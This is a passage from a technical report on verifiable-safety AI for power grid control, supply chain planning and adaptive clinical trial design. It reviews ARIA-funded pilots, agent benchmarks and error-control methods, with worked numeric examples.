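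Cui, Jiang and Zhang used this idea in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2022). They designed neural networks whose response could only increase with frequency and was zero at normal frequency, then trained them to keep costs and frequency deviations low. Each controller needed only local measurements. The proof covered the nonlinear swing equations of a whole network of generators. In simulations of a 39-bus model of the New England grid, the controllers did better than the best version of the conventional linear response.

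A grid can return to a stable state and still be outside its frequency limits. Suppose a 1 GW power station fails and nothing replaces it, while damping and batteries together provide 2 GW for each hertz of deviation. The frequency then settles 0.5 Hz low, at 49.5 Hz. After a loss of 1.5 GW it would settle at 49.25 Hz, which is stable but too low. A useful specification therefore has to state the largest loss the grid must withstand. The model also has to include how much charge the battery has and how long it takes to respond, because a battery that acts on an old measurement may push the frequency the wrong way.

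### SAGEflex

ARIA's pilot at Oxford, SAGEflex, concerned grid-edge devices, meaning electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. Britain expects to add millions of them over the next decade. Small changes in when they use power could provide as much flexibility as several large power stations, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*. It would be hard for a central computer to collect data from every device, solve one very large optimisation problem and send back instructions in time.

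The team, led by Thomas Morstyn with Jakob Foerster, wanted each device to make its own decisions instead, using the multi-agent reinforcement learning that operators have so far avoided. *ARIA SAGEflex*, a page from Morstyn's laboratory, PSAL Oxford, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that smart flexibility could save $270 billion worldwide on strengthening networks by 2040. If Britain's share of the savings matched its roughly 3% share of the world economy, it would save about $8 billion, or about $540 million a year over 15 years, which is enough to meet ARIA's threshold. But these savings come from flexibility itself, and operators could get some of them through simple timers and cheaper night-time tariffs.

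The pilot ran from 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*. The team planned to produce a curriculum of test problems and a software platform for training and comparing controllers. It also planned to extend the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper workflow and find out what a gatekeeper would need in this domain.

Its main published result is a training method, presented in *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026). The paper simulates 1,000 homes on a standard test network with 123 buses. Each home has a battery, a heat pump or a small generator, controlled by its own neural network of 16 hidden units. Every 15 minutes, the neural network chooses how much power to use based on eight local measurements, such as the price, the outdoor temperature and the local voltage, without communicating with other homes.

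The model of the environment includes batteries that lose efficiency at low power, as real ones do, and houses that warm and cool according to their insulation. Zhou and colleagues put the full alternating-current equations into the training, so the program could calculate how a change in one home's power would affect voltages across the network. Most learning methods instead treat the grid as a black box and learn its behaviour by trial and error. The training penalises the controllers for breaking a limit and adjusts the penalty as it proceeds.

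The specification required voltages to stay within 5% of normal. On one test day, controllers trained without this limit let the voltage rise to 8.6% above normal, while those trained with it let the voltage rise to about 6% above normal. Training with the limit cut the worst violation by about three-quarters but did not eliminate it, and the day's costs rose from $4,452 to $4,724, or about 6%.

Training took 15 minutes on one workstation graphics card. The best rival learning method took three to five times as long to reach the same cost. Over 31 days not used in training, the controllers' costs were about 12% lower than those of a simple baseline that left the batteries idle and ran the generators at full power all the time. Because this baseline was easy to beat, the comparison shows that the controllers learned something useful, but not how much they would save an operator who already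 manages such devices sensibly.

This work by Zhou and colleagues reports measured violations but provides no certificate that limits them. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) has a similar weakness. It coordinates buildings with solar panels and batteries, and requires their average total use of grid power to stay below a threshold. A load can meet an average limit and still overload a cable. For example, if a cable can carry 100 kilowatts (kW), a load that alternates evenly between 60 and 120 kW averages 90 kW but overloads the cable half the time. The University of Oxford page *Martin Doff-Sotta*, which describes a separate project on provably safe grid control, states that most AI approaches to energy systems lack formal safety guarantees.

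Without communication, a gatekeeper is harder to build because no single device receives all 1,000 commands. Suppose a street has 100 homes, each with a 7 kW car charger, and a cable that can carry 200 kW for the chargers. If the homes can't communicate, the operator can guarantee the cable's safety only by limiting each charger to 2 kW, even when most of the others are off. A gatekeeper that could monitor every charger could let 28 of them run at full power, using 196 kW. The operator would have to choose between slow charging for everyone and a communication system that must itself be reliable.

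The team's other listed output, as PSAL Oxford describes it, uses reinforcement learning to vary the power limits of the processors in an AI data centre, so that the centre uses less electricity when the grid's frequency falls. In *GridFlexDC*, Oxford University Innovation offers what seems to be the same or a closely related technology for licensing. It says that the method delays computing by only 0.08%, and that operators seldom call on this kind of response, with less than 1% of the available capacity activated in Britain in 2024.

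Both outputs are about better controllers, and neither is a working gatekeeper. The team may have had little chance to build one, because during the pilot ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area that was supposed to supply most of the tools. SAGEflex showed that people can write a detailed model of a local grid and train 1,000 controllers on it with little compute. A verifier would still have to prove that the 5% voltage limit holds for every pattern of weather and demand that the model includes.

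### SAINTES

In the other energy pilot, SAINTES at the University of Exeter, Dawei Qiu and Zhong Fan planned to develop safe and scalable AI tools to advise people who run energy systems. The university advertised two 15-month research posts starting on 27 January 2025. The researchers were to publish their results and release open-source tools for simulation and decision-making.

These plans are much less specific than SAGEflex's. The advertisement does not name a type of grid, a safety specification or a method of proof, so readers cannot tell whether the advice would come with a guarantee. A tool that recommends which power stations to start the next day would be a reasonable first target, since engineers would have hours to check its recommendations.

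### What operators already automate

Grids already depend heavily on automatic control. Generators adjust their output when the frequency changes, and protective relays disconnect a faulty line in about a tenth of a second. Many operators use software to correct the remaining frequency error over the following minutes. Optimisation programs help choose which power stations to start and how much each should produce, and other programs repeatedly check whether the grid could survive the next failure.

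AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* argues that AI could react to signs of trouble in milliseconds, much faster than current safeguards, but would first need mathematical guarantees. Protective relays are already very fast, though, so AI would be more useful for recognising a problem building up across many lines before any of them reaches its limit.

Operators are also trying out AI, mostly for advice. In June 2025, NESO finished a three-month project that included Volta, a prototype meant to support decisions in the control room (*NESO's AI First design discovery and prototyping*). The Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator* describes work on explainable AI for setting Britain's reserve, the spare capacity that covers unexpected changes in supply or demand. RTE contributes to AINETUS, an open-source project that, according to LF Energy, gives operators AI advice under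 time pressure. RTE researchers also co-wrote *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of test problems for multi-agent learning in grid operations.

Control-room engineers can try AI tools that give them advice without a proof of safety, because they can compare the advice with the output of their existing software and ignore it if it looks wrong. They could not check every decision this way if a million home batteries each chose a new power level every 15 minutes.

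## Supply chains and logistics

Supply chain planners decide how much of each product to hold, when to order more and from whom, and which vehicle carries which goods by which route. They usually have hours or days to make a decision because warehouses can store goods, whereas a grid can store very little electricity.

Many of the limits on these decisions are exact. A plan must not put 21 pallets on a lorry that holds 20, or deliver at noon to a shop that accepts goods only before 10. Many medicines have to stay between 2 and 8°C, and some customers refuse any with less than six months of shelf life left. Planners can't promise that a product will never run out, but they can limit the probability to, say, 1%. *ReflectiChain* (2026), which describes an AI agent for supply chains, also includes rules about procedures and suppliers, such as requiring inspection before shipping and letting no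 supplier provide more than half of the volume.

These limits affect one another. According to *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026), delivery windows change the order in which a van can visit its customers, and a low-cost route may still break the rules. Planning software may also lack some of the rules. *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (2026) gives examples from log transport, such as a rule that a group of lorries can't visit two particular sets of forest blocks on the same day. Enforcing such rules makes plans more workable but can make them more expensive.

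### Robust optimisation and chance constraints

Robust optimisation looks for the cheapest plan that works in every case on a list. Planners choose a decision *x* to

minimise c(x), subject to g(x, u) ≤ 0 for every u in U

where *c* is the cost, *u* stands for the uncertain quantities, *U* is the set of values they might take, and *g* is positive when the plan breaks a limit. This is how a world model treats Knightian uncertainty. The guarantee covers every case in *U* and nothing outside it.

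A chance constraint allows occasional failures:

P(g(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ξ is a random quantity with a given probability distribution, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of breaking the limit. The constraint caps the probability that the plan fails but not how badly it fails, and the cap holds only if the distribution is right.

For example, suppose a box keeps vaccines cold for 96 hours. One route takes 72 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 12 hours, and another takes 80 hours, with a standard deviation of 4. If journey times follow a normal distribution, the first route takes more than 96 hours about 2.3% of the time and the second about 0.003%. A planner who accepts at most a 1% risk has to choose the second route, even though it is slower on average. A planner using robust optimisation would need a maximum time for each route, and would reject any route whose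 maximum was above 96 hours.

### How much stock is enough?

A warehouse sells an average of 100 boxes of a medicine a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and resupply takes 9 days. When the warehouse reorders, it needs enough stock to last until the delivery arrives.

Demand over the nine days averages 900 boxes. If the days are independent, their variances add up to 9 × 20², or 60², so the standard deviation is 60. A normally distributed quantity stays below its mean plus 2.33 standard deviations 99% of the time. The warehouse therefore needs 900 + 2.33 × 60, or about 1,040 boxes, to cover demand with 99% probability.

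Now suppose demand on all nine days is perfectly correlated, perhaps because a flu outbreak raises it on every day. The daily standard deviations then add up to 180. The same 1,040 boxes are only 0.78 standard deviations above the average, so the risk of running out is about 22% instead of 1%, even though the distribution of demand on any single day is unchanged.

Real demand is usually somewhere in between. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) used six months of sales records from 99 vending machines and found a correlation of 0.21 between one day's sales and the next. If the warehouse's demand had the same correlation, fading over the following days, 1,040 boxes would cover demand with about 97.3% probability, so the warehouse would run out almost three times as often as planned.

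The warehouse can also drop the assumption of a normal distribution. For any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Cantelli's inequality states that

P(demand ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

The right-hand side falls to 1% when *k* is √99, or about 9.95. The stock needed is then 900 + 9.95 × 60, or about 1,497 boxes. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf as an early example of inventory planning with a partly unknown distribution.

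But this bound still uses a standard deviation of 60, which assumes that demand on each day is independent. If demand on different days rises and falls together, 1,497 boxes guarantee only about a 92% chance of having enough stock. The table gives the stock needed to guarantee 99% in each case.

| What the planner assumes | Days are independent | Days move together perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Demand is normal | 1,040 | 1,319 |
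| Only the mean and standard deviation of nine-day demand | 1,497 | 2,691 |

Robust optimisation doesn't require knowing how demand is correlated from day to day. If daily demand never exceeds 140 boxes, 1,260 boxes (9 × 140) are always enough for nine days. But the 140-box limit is hard to justify. Under the normal distribution, demand would exceed it on about eight days a year, though a single such day would rarely empty the warehouse.

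Extra stock can break other limits, such as shelf life. If the warehouse sells 100 boxes a day, it needs about 15 days to sell 1,497 boxes, so it will normally have to throw some away if the medicine lasts only 14 days.

### When people react to the plan

The supplier is another weak point. If a delivery takes 10 days instead of 9, the original 1,040 boxes have only about a 74% chance of covering demand, even if each day's demand is independent of the others. A supplier short of stock may also serve a larger customer first, and the warehouse can't derive that business decision from the laws of physics.

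Past sales are an unreliable guide to demand because they depend partly on what the seller did. In the simulator that Shi and colleagues built from the vending records, a fully stocked machine sells about 1.42 times as much as a typical real one, partly because fuller shelves attract more customers. If the warehouse's customers responded in the same way, the planned stock of 1,040 boxes would itself raise average demand over nine days from 900 to 1,278 boxes, and the stock would usually run out.

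Firms also react to one another. Suppose two hospitals each need 800 boxes, but their supplier has only 1,000 and shares them in proportion to orders. If both order 800, each gets 500. If one orders 1,600 instead, it gets 667, so the other has a reason to do the same. If both do, the supplier sees orders for 3,200 boxes when the real need is 1,600, and may expand production just before the extra orders disappear. Reactions like this contribute to the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in what customers buy become large swings in orders further up the supply chain.

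Engineers can include such reactions in the world model as Knightian uncertainty, but guaranteeing supply across a range wide enough to include a doubling of orders would require a lot of stock. A guarantee about lorry capacity or storage temperature is therefore likely to be more useful than a guarantee of never running out.

### SAILS

HASH's pilot for ARIA, SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management), focused on biopharmaceuticals, where a late or spoiled delivery can harm a patient. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* reports more than 100 interviews in 2025 with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies. The team also built a library of supply-chain processes and worked with the University of Oxford and other ARIA-funded researchers to model them mathematically. HASH and Oxford set out to model processes such as choosing safety stock, as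 in the warehouse example, and handling medicines that get too warm.

Many of the models are Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places. A token might represent a batch of vaccine, and the places might be a lorry, a quarantine area and a hospital. A program can search every sequence of moves that the model allows and prove that no overheated batch reaches the hospital without passing an inspection. In a post published by Ink & Switch, Dei Vilkinsons, HASH's chief executive, describes an extension in which each token also carries changing quantities, such as a batch's temperature exposure and remaining shelf life. HASH has released Petrinaut, an open-source program for building these models.

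HASH's report describes six applications:

- managing the temperature of shipments
- overseeing suppliers
- responding to disruptions
- planning capacity 5 to 10 years ahead
- optimising production schedules
- transferring drug recipes from the laboratory to the factory

The temperature system would forecast when a shipment was likely to get too warm, then reroute it or pause it in cold storage. One of its safety rules forbids delivering a batch that has failed or still needs an assessment, and this rule is a good candidate for proof. Another requires the system to always detect temperature problems correctly. No proof about software can ensure this, because the sensor may be broken or in the coolest corner of the container. A third forbids any action that increases the risk of overheating, which could stop the system from using a slightly warmer route to reach a hospital that has run out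 of the product.

Other requirements are harder to state. The disruption system should avoid "disproportionate harm" to particular regions or groups of patients, and people would have to agree on what that means before anyone could verify it. For capacity planning, HASH acknowledges that it can offer only probability estimates that depend on the assumptions used.

HASH found in its interviews that access to usable data was the most consistent barrier, and that experts often keep the reasons for their decisions in their heads. This suggests that modelling the goods is not the main obstacle. Many interviewees preferred to approve or change the AI's recommendations and did not want full automation soon. When they couldn't see the reasoning behind a recommendation, they often repeated the analysis by hand. A certificate might save them some of that work if they trusted the model behind it.

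HASH sells software for these problems and summarised the interviews itself, so this is not independent evidence, although the reluctance to automate that it reports does little to support its case. HASH also cites figures from IQVIA, a health-data company, according to which the pharmaceutical industry loses more than $35 billion a year worldwide to temperature problems. Certified AI could prevent only part of those losses.

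There is much less evidence from real operations. HASH generated synthetic data to build prototypes without companies' private records, and in its report on the 2025 work it planned pilots with multinational firms for 2026. In May 2026, HASH wrote that it had been working with firms to develop, test and deploy solutions. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview published that June, HASH's chief technology officer mentioned pilots that the company was running. None of these accounts names a partner or gives a result. ARIA, which funds the work, says the team "identified and validated" the most promising applications, but HASH's report lists validating them among its tasks for 2026. No independent evaluation appears to be public. SAILS has shown that people can build detailed models of these processes, but it has not yet shown that certified AI runs a supply chain better than existing methods.

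### AI agents in charge of stock and routes

Other researchers have tested language models on these decisions, mostly in simulations and without safety certificates. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models 200 planning problems to solve without optimisation software. A program checked each answer against every constraint. Even the best model broke at least one constraint, or gave no usable answer, in 35% of the problems. On average, the models met every constraint in 79% of the order-fulfilment problems but only 42% of the vehicle-routing problems, where individual models ranged from 10% to 80%.

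Language models would be a poor choice for checking vehicle routes. *Self-Guided LLM Reasoning for Error Diagnosis in Vehicle Routing Problems* (2026) found that they were good at noticing overloaded vehicles but noticeably worse when vehicles also had to collect goods. Newer models may do better. A gatekeeper running the same checks would have blocked every invalid plan.

An agent can still perform poorly when its invalid actions are blocked. In AutoVend, each agent ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It chose from 1,372 products, set prices, ordered stock and paid for each visit to a machine. A conventional set of stock rules finished with about 211,000 yuan. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000, but the other four models did worse than the rules, averaging between 92,000 and 148,000. Each model had only three runs, all in the same simulated world.

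In one run, the model Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites with products the warehouse didn't have enough of. The simulator rejected all 49 allocations, and the model ended the day and waited for a delivery. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, made four impossible allocations, corrected the problem, then made the same four allocations five days later.

Long and colleagues tested agents in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next firm up the chain. With the best set-up, the agents' average costs were 80% lower than those of student teams. But two of the older models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Results also varied widely between runs with the same settings. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644.

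Orders varied between runs even when customers bought exactly four units every week, and the variation was larger further up the chain. The agents themselves therefore added uncertainty that a model of customer demand would leave out. Taking the most common answer from 100 attempts at each decision did not solve the problem. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) similarly found that short-sighted agents contributed to the bullwhip effect, and that sharing information improved coordination.

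A simple spending cap cut the average cost of runs with Qwen-3 4B, a small model, by 22% and the cost of the worst run by 45%. The cap is a basic gatekeeper that guarantees a limit on spending, but not that customers get their beer. The researchers set it at twice total customer demand, which a real firm would not know in advance. Training the model on simulated supply chains reduced its average cost by 40% but provided no guarantee.

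There is less evidence from real businesses. *Agentic AI Sustainability Assessment for Supply Chain Document Insights* (2025) relays a report that a language-model planning system at a retailer improved plan accuracy by 22% and cut data-processing time by about 40%. These reported gains came from help with planning, not autonomous control.

People may still be useful even when the AI is fairly good. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 1,320 inventory problems. A standard inventory formula scored 0.445, a language model alone 0.494, and a language model that could follow or override the formula 0.538 (higher is better). The language model was better at noticing sudden changes in demand, but sometimes mistook random variation for a real change.

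In a classroom experiment with 69 participants and three of the problems, the combined system scored 0.482 on its own and 0.534 when a person made the final decision. People sometimes noticed lost orders that the AI failed to detect. A certificate for the warehouse's 1,040 boxes would not cover a lost order either, because it holds only if the delivery arrives after nine days.

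## Clinical trial design

A clinical trial compares a treatment with an alternative, such as a placebo. Before it starts, the designers decide how many patients to enrol, how to assign them to treatments, what to measure and how strong the evidence must be. Trials fit ARIA's seven criteria less well than the other main domains do, but designers can guarantee how often their procedure will lead to a wrong conclusion without knowing what the drug will do.

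Researchers running a clinical trial can calculate some probabilities without knowing anything about the disease, because they create much of the randomness themselves. Suppose they draw lots to give a drug to four of eight patients, and exactly those four recover. If the drug does nothing, the same four would have recovered anyway. There are 70 ways to choose four patients from eight, so the chance that a fair draw picked exactly those four is 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. Grid operators, by contrast, can't control when the wind blows. *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2024) extends this kind of reasoning to trials with several stages.

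### False positives and missed effects

The type I error rate is the probability that researchers conclude from a trial that a useless treatment has an effect. The usual 5% threshold covers mistakes in both directions, so a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing better than the alternative.

Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size. If 50% of patients recover on a placebo and 60% on the drug, a trial needs about 385 patients in each group to have 80% power. If only 55% recover on the drug, the same trial has about 28% power. Designers therefore have to guess how well the drug works to calculate power, but they can limit type I error without that guess.

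If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of succeeding in a trial, the share of successful drugs that are useless can be much higher than 2.5%. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, in trials with 80% power. About 80 of the effective drugs and about 22 of the 900 useless ones succeed, so about 22% of the successes are false.

Many trials test several treatments or groups of patients, so they have several chances of a false positive. *interAdapt* (2014), which presents a tool for designing trials, defines strong control as a limit on the probability of even one false positive that holds whatever the true success rates are. In the terms of guaranteed-safe AI, strong control treats the unknown success rates as Knightian uncertainty.

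### Looking at the data more than once

Researchers often want to check the results partway through, because it would be wrong to keep giving patients a placebo once the drug has clearly worked. Each such check, called an interim analysis, adds another chance of a false positive.

Suppose a drug has no effect, and researchers stop the trial as soon as a test is significant at the 5% level. With two equally spaced looks at the data, about 8.3% of such trials produce a false positive, and with five looks about 14% do. The figure for two looks is below 10% because the second look includes the data from the first, so the two results tend to agree.

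Statisticians can bring the total back to 5% by making the threshold at each look stricter. Pocock's method uses the same threshold every time, while O'Brien and Fleming's requires very strong evidence at early looks and less at later ones. The table gives the thresholds for five equally spaced looks.

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
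| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Total false positives | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's method makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that runs to the end needs over 20% more patients than a single-look trial with the same power. O'Brien and Fleming's method needs only about 3% more.

Alpha spending is more flexible, because researchers don't have to fix the number of looks in advance. They decide how much of the 5% they may use by each stage of the trial. For example, they might use 1% halfway through and leave 4% for the end. The final threshold can then be about 4.5% instead of 4%, because some trials that would have produced a false positive at the end have already stopped.

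### Adaptive designs

An adaptive design lets researchers change a trial in response to its early results, in ways they specified before it began. They may stop the trial early, enrol more patients, drop a dose that isn't working, or concentrate on the patients who seem to benefit. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common rules, has drafted a guideline on such trials, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). The draft warns that changing the number of patients in response to the estimated effect can more than double the type I error rate if the analysis ignores the change.

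Response-adaptive randomization assigns more of the later patients to whichever treatment has done better so far. This may spare some patients an inferior treatment, but it can bias the results if patients' chances of recovery change during the trial. Suppose 50 of the first 100 patients get a useless drug and the other 50 get a placebo. The drug looks slightly better by chance, so 80 of the next 100 patients get it. Meanwhile, better general care raises the expected recovery rate from 40% to 60% in both groups. On average, 68 of the 130 patients on the drug recover (52%), compared with 32 of the 70 on the placebo (46%). The drug appears to help only because a larger share of its patients joined after care improved.

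Researchers can prevent this by comparing patients only with others who joined in the same period, but corrections may reduce power. *Familywise error control in multi-armed response-adaptive trials* (2018) tested a randomization rule meant to inflate type I error. Ordinary tests did not control the error rate. Tests adjusted for the adaptation did, but they lost a great deal of power.

### From selected points to whole regions

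Designers can calculate the error rate of a simple trial, but a complex adaptive design may have too many possible paths for that, so they usually simulate it. For example, they assume that half the patients recover on every treatment, run the trial many times on a computer, and count the false positives. If the true error rate is 2.5%, 100,000 runs usually give an estimate within 0.1 percentage points of it.

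Each simulation covers only one set of assumptions. With four treatments and recovery rates in steps of one percentage point, there are about 104 million combinations, and designers usually check only a few. *A response-adaptive multi-arm design for continuous endpoints* (2024) sets its threshold at the strictest value needed in any of a chosen set of scenarios, which gives no guarantee for scenarios outside the set. The paper also proposes controlling only the average error rate to preserve power, but an average of 5% across ten scenarios could mean 2% in nine of them and 32% in the tenth.

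In an abstract for his talk *Rigorous validation with proof by simulation*, the statistician Michael Sklar warns that optimisation favours designs that produce false positives in places nobody checks. An AI system that searches millions of designs for the most powerful one may therefore find one that looks safe only at the tested points.

*Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods* (Yang, Thompson and Sklar, 2022) presents a way to limit the error rate at success rates that were not simulated. The method divides the possible success rates into small regions, called tiles, and simulates the trial at one point in each. It then uses an inequality to limit how much the error rate can change between that point and the rest of the tile. The error rate changes gradually because a trial in which 50% of patients recover produces almost the same range of results as one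 in which 50.1% do.

For a trial whose result follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the inequality is

f(θ₀ + v) ≤ f(θ₀)^(1 − 1/q) × exp((q − 1)v²/2)

Here θ₀ is the true effect assumed in the simulation, *v* is the distance to another possible effect, and *f* is the probability of a false positive. The inequality holds for any *q* of at least 1, so designers can choose the *q* that gives the lowest limit.

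Suppose the test has a false-positive rate of 1.36% for a slightly harmful drug, with an effect of −0.25. For a drug with no effect, *v* is 0.25 and the best *q* is about 11.7, which gives a limit of 2.73%, a little above the true rate of 2.5%. If designers simulate at −0.05 instead, the limit falls to about 2.55%. They can therefore get as close to the true rate as they like by using smaller tiles, though this takes more computing.

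Yang and his co-authors applied the method to a design suggested by an FDA official. The trial compares three treatments with a control in up to 800 patients. At several interim analyses, researchers may drop treatments, stop the trial or choose one treatment for a second stage. A Bayesian model combines information from all the groups. The authors adjusted the final threshold to keep the type I error rate at or below 2.5% whenever each group's success rate is between about 27% and 73%.

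The calculation used 38.6 million tiles and 960 billion simulated trials, and took five days on one graphics processor. To save time, it used large tiles and fewer simulations where false positives were rare. Using the smallest tiles everywhere would have required about 160 million times as many simulations. Random error in the simulations used up an estimated 0.16 percentage points of the permitted 2.5% false positive rate, and the gaps between points used up an estimated 0.06.

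The error rate was highest when two treatments matched the control, at a success rate of about 62%, and the third did much worse, at 27%, rather than when all three matched the control. The third treatment's poor result made the groups look less similar, so the model combined less of their data and was more likely to approve one of the useless treatments. If the third treatment's success rate could be below 27%, which the proof does not cover, the worst error rate would rise to about 3.1%.

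This is probably the closest match to guaranteed-safe AI in any of the first domains. The statistical model is the world model, the 2.5% limit is the safety specification, and the simulations and inequality are the verifier. The method works for any decision rule that a computer can run, and Yang and colleagues speculate that a neural network could decide which treatment each patient gets.

The guarantee applies to the average over the thresholds that random simulations might have produced, so one unlucky threshold could give an error rate above 2.5%. The computing needed grows quickly with the number of unknown quantities, and the examples have at most four. Checking the result may mean repeating the simulations, which is much slower than checking an ordinary proof. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025) describes a method that needs less computing than scanning a whole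 grid, but its error guarantee holds only as the number of patients becomes very large.

The method may also be hard to transfer to engineering. In a trial, random variation between patients makes the error rate change smoothly, but a small change in a physical system can have a sudden effect, such as a relay switching off a line.

### What error control leaves out

A trial can have a perfectly controlled type I error rate and still lead to the approval of a bad drug because its designers measured the wrong thing. For example, if a drug lowers blood pressure but doesn't prevent strokes, a trial that measures only blood pressure will correctly show an effect that patients care little about.

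Missing data can make a trial show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose 100 patients take a useless drug and 50 recover, the same rate as on the placebo. If 20 of the patients who didn't recover leave because of side effects, the recovery rate among the remaining 80 is 62.5%. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but it doesn't control who leaves.

Randomly assigning volunteers to receive a drug does not make them representative, because researchers cannot randomly choose who agrees to take part. A result from healthy people in their forties may not apply to an 80-year-old who takes six other medicines.

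Trials can also miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, there is about a 67% chance that no cases will occur in a trial that gives it to 400 people. If the trial stops after 200 because the drug is working well, that chance rises to 82%. Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the benefit, because trials are more likely to stop when the results are unusually good.

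If doctors in an adaptive trial know the rule for enlarging it and learn the new target size, they may be able to work out how well the drug is doing, and this may affect whom they enrol. The simulations don't cover this, so regulators want an independent committee to keep interim results confidential.

### The Oxford and Lindus Health pilot

ARIA's pilot in this domain was a collaboration between Lindus Health, a company that runs trials for drug developers, and Nobuko Yoshida's group at Oxford. Lindus Health (2025) describes the goal as an AI system that recommends good trial designs and provides "verifiable safety guarantees", but doesn't specify what the team would prove. It could have been a limit on type I error, or something simpler, such as that no patient who fails a safety test goes on to receive the drug.

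The company expected the system to make trials substantially quicker to set up, cheaper and more accurate, but it gave no figures or method for estimating these improvements. Clinical Insider's *Lindus receives UK funding for safe AI trial design optimization project* (2025) repeats the predictions without independent evidence.

In July 2025, Lindus Health presented a working AI tool that turns a diagram of a trial into the software that runs it. The meeting is summarised in *Emerging Programs AI Workgroup Meeting #5* (2025) from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), which brings together regulators, companies and researchers. Conventional code handles the standard parts, while AI agents translate written instructions into rules, such as when a form should appear. The agents work only in a test environment and can't see patient data, and a person must review their output before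 anyone uses it.

These restrictions work like a simple gatekeeper, with a person doing the checking. But the summary doesn't mention ARIA or any proof, so the tool may be unrelated to the pilot. The partners don't appear to have published a proved property, a verified tool or any measured savings from the project.

The tool illustrates that a proof can't ensure that what people write down is what they want. Small differences in wording can change how the agents interpret an instruction. For example, "measure blood pressure within two days of the dose" could mean before the dose, after it, or either.

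### What regulators accept

ICH member regulators endorsed the draft E20 guideline on adaptive trials for consultation in June 2025, and the FDA published it that September as non-binding guidance. Under the draft, companies running trials to confirm that a drug works should specify adaptations in advance, justify them, control type I error, and generally limit the adaptations' number and complexity. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that companies objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than conventional ones.

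Companies may use simulations but should provide additional justification if they need them to establish the type I error rate. They should show that their grid of assumptions covers every plausible case and is fine enough, for example because the error rate only rises or only falls between points. In the four-group trial, the error rate both rose and fell. A proof covering whole tiles would settle whether the grid is fine enough, but regulators would still have to judge whether the grid covers the right range and whether the statistical model is suitable.

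Regulators also want people to be able to overrule the plan. If two doses work equally well but the higher one turns out to be less safe, the committee should be free to choose the lower one. The FDA's E20 draft therefore generally recommends methods that control type I error even if the committee departs from the planned rule. Berry Consultants, a firm that designs adaptive trials, replied that such methods may be so conservative that the trial loses its intended efficiency. Wherever people can depart from a certified AI's plan, its designers would face the same choice between efficiency and a guarantee that still holds after a departure.

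Many designs include a futility rule for stopping a trial that is unlikely to succeed. Designers can calculate the type I error rate as if no trial ever stopped for futility. Stopping for futility can only prevent false positives, so the limit on that rate holds whether or not the committee follows the rule. The calculation is a conservative over-approximation.

Bayesian methods are more controversial, particularly when they add data from earlier trials. Suppose a drug does nothing and 50% of patients recover anyway. If a trial of 200 patients counts as a success when at least 115 recover, the chance of a false positive is about 2%. Now suppose the researchers include 100 patients from an earlier trial, of whom 60 happened to recover, and enrol only 100 new ones. They need only 55 more recoveries, so the chance of a false positive rises to about 18%.

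Bayesian methods can also keep the usual type I error rate. The American Statistical Association's *SC7 Handouts* (2020) describe a COVID vaccine trial that would stop early if the probability that the vaccine worked was high enough. The designers set the probability required at each interim analysis so that the overall type I error rate would be 2.5%.

The E20 draft allows Bayesian methods when the reasons are clear and the conclusions robust, but regulators have not fully agreed on that part of the text. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) summarises a separate draft, published in January 2026, which includes recommendations on using Bayesian methods for a trial's main conclusion. The FDA expects these methods to be especially useful for rare diseases and children, where there are few patients to enrol. The European Medicines Agency (EMA)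 is at an earlier stage. *EMA Seeks To Improve Regulatory Clarity On Bayesian Methods In Clinical Trials* (Slawther, 2026) reports on a concept paper that will shape the agency's future guidelines.

Guidance on AI is more general. In a January 2025 draft, the FDA recommended that companies define what an AI model is for, assess the risk if it is wrong, and show that it is credible for that use. In January 2026, the FDA and EMA issued ten shared principles for AI in drug development. According to CTTI, regulators at the July 2025 meeting asked how existing software validation methods could apply to AI agents, and participants considered human review essential no matter how good the AI became. A certificate would therefore probably have to support expert review at first, not replace it.

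## Telecommunications and computer networks

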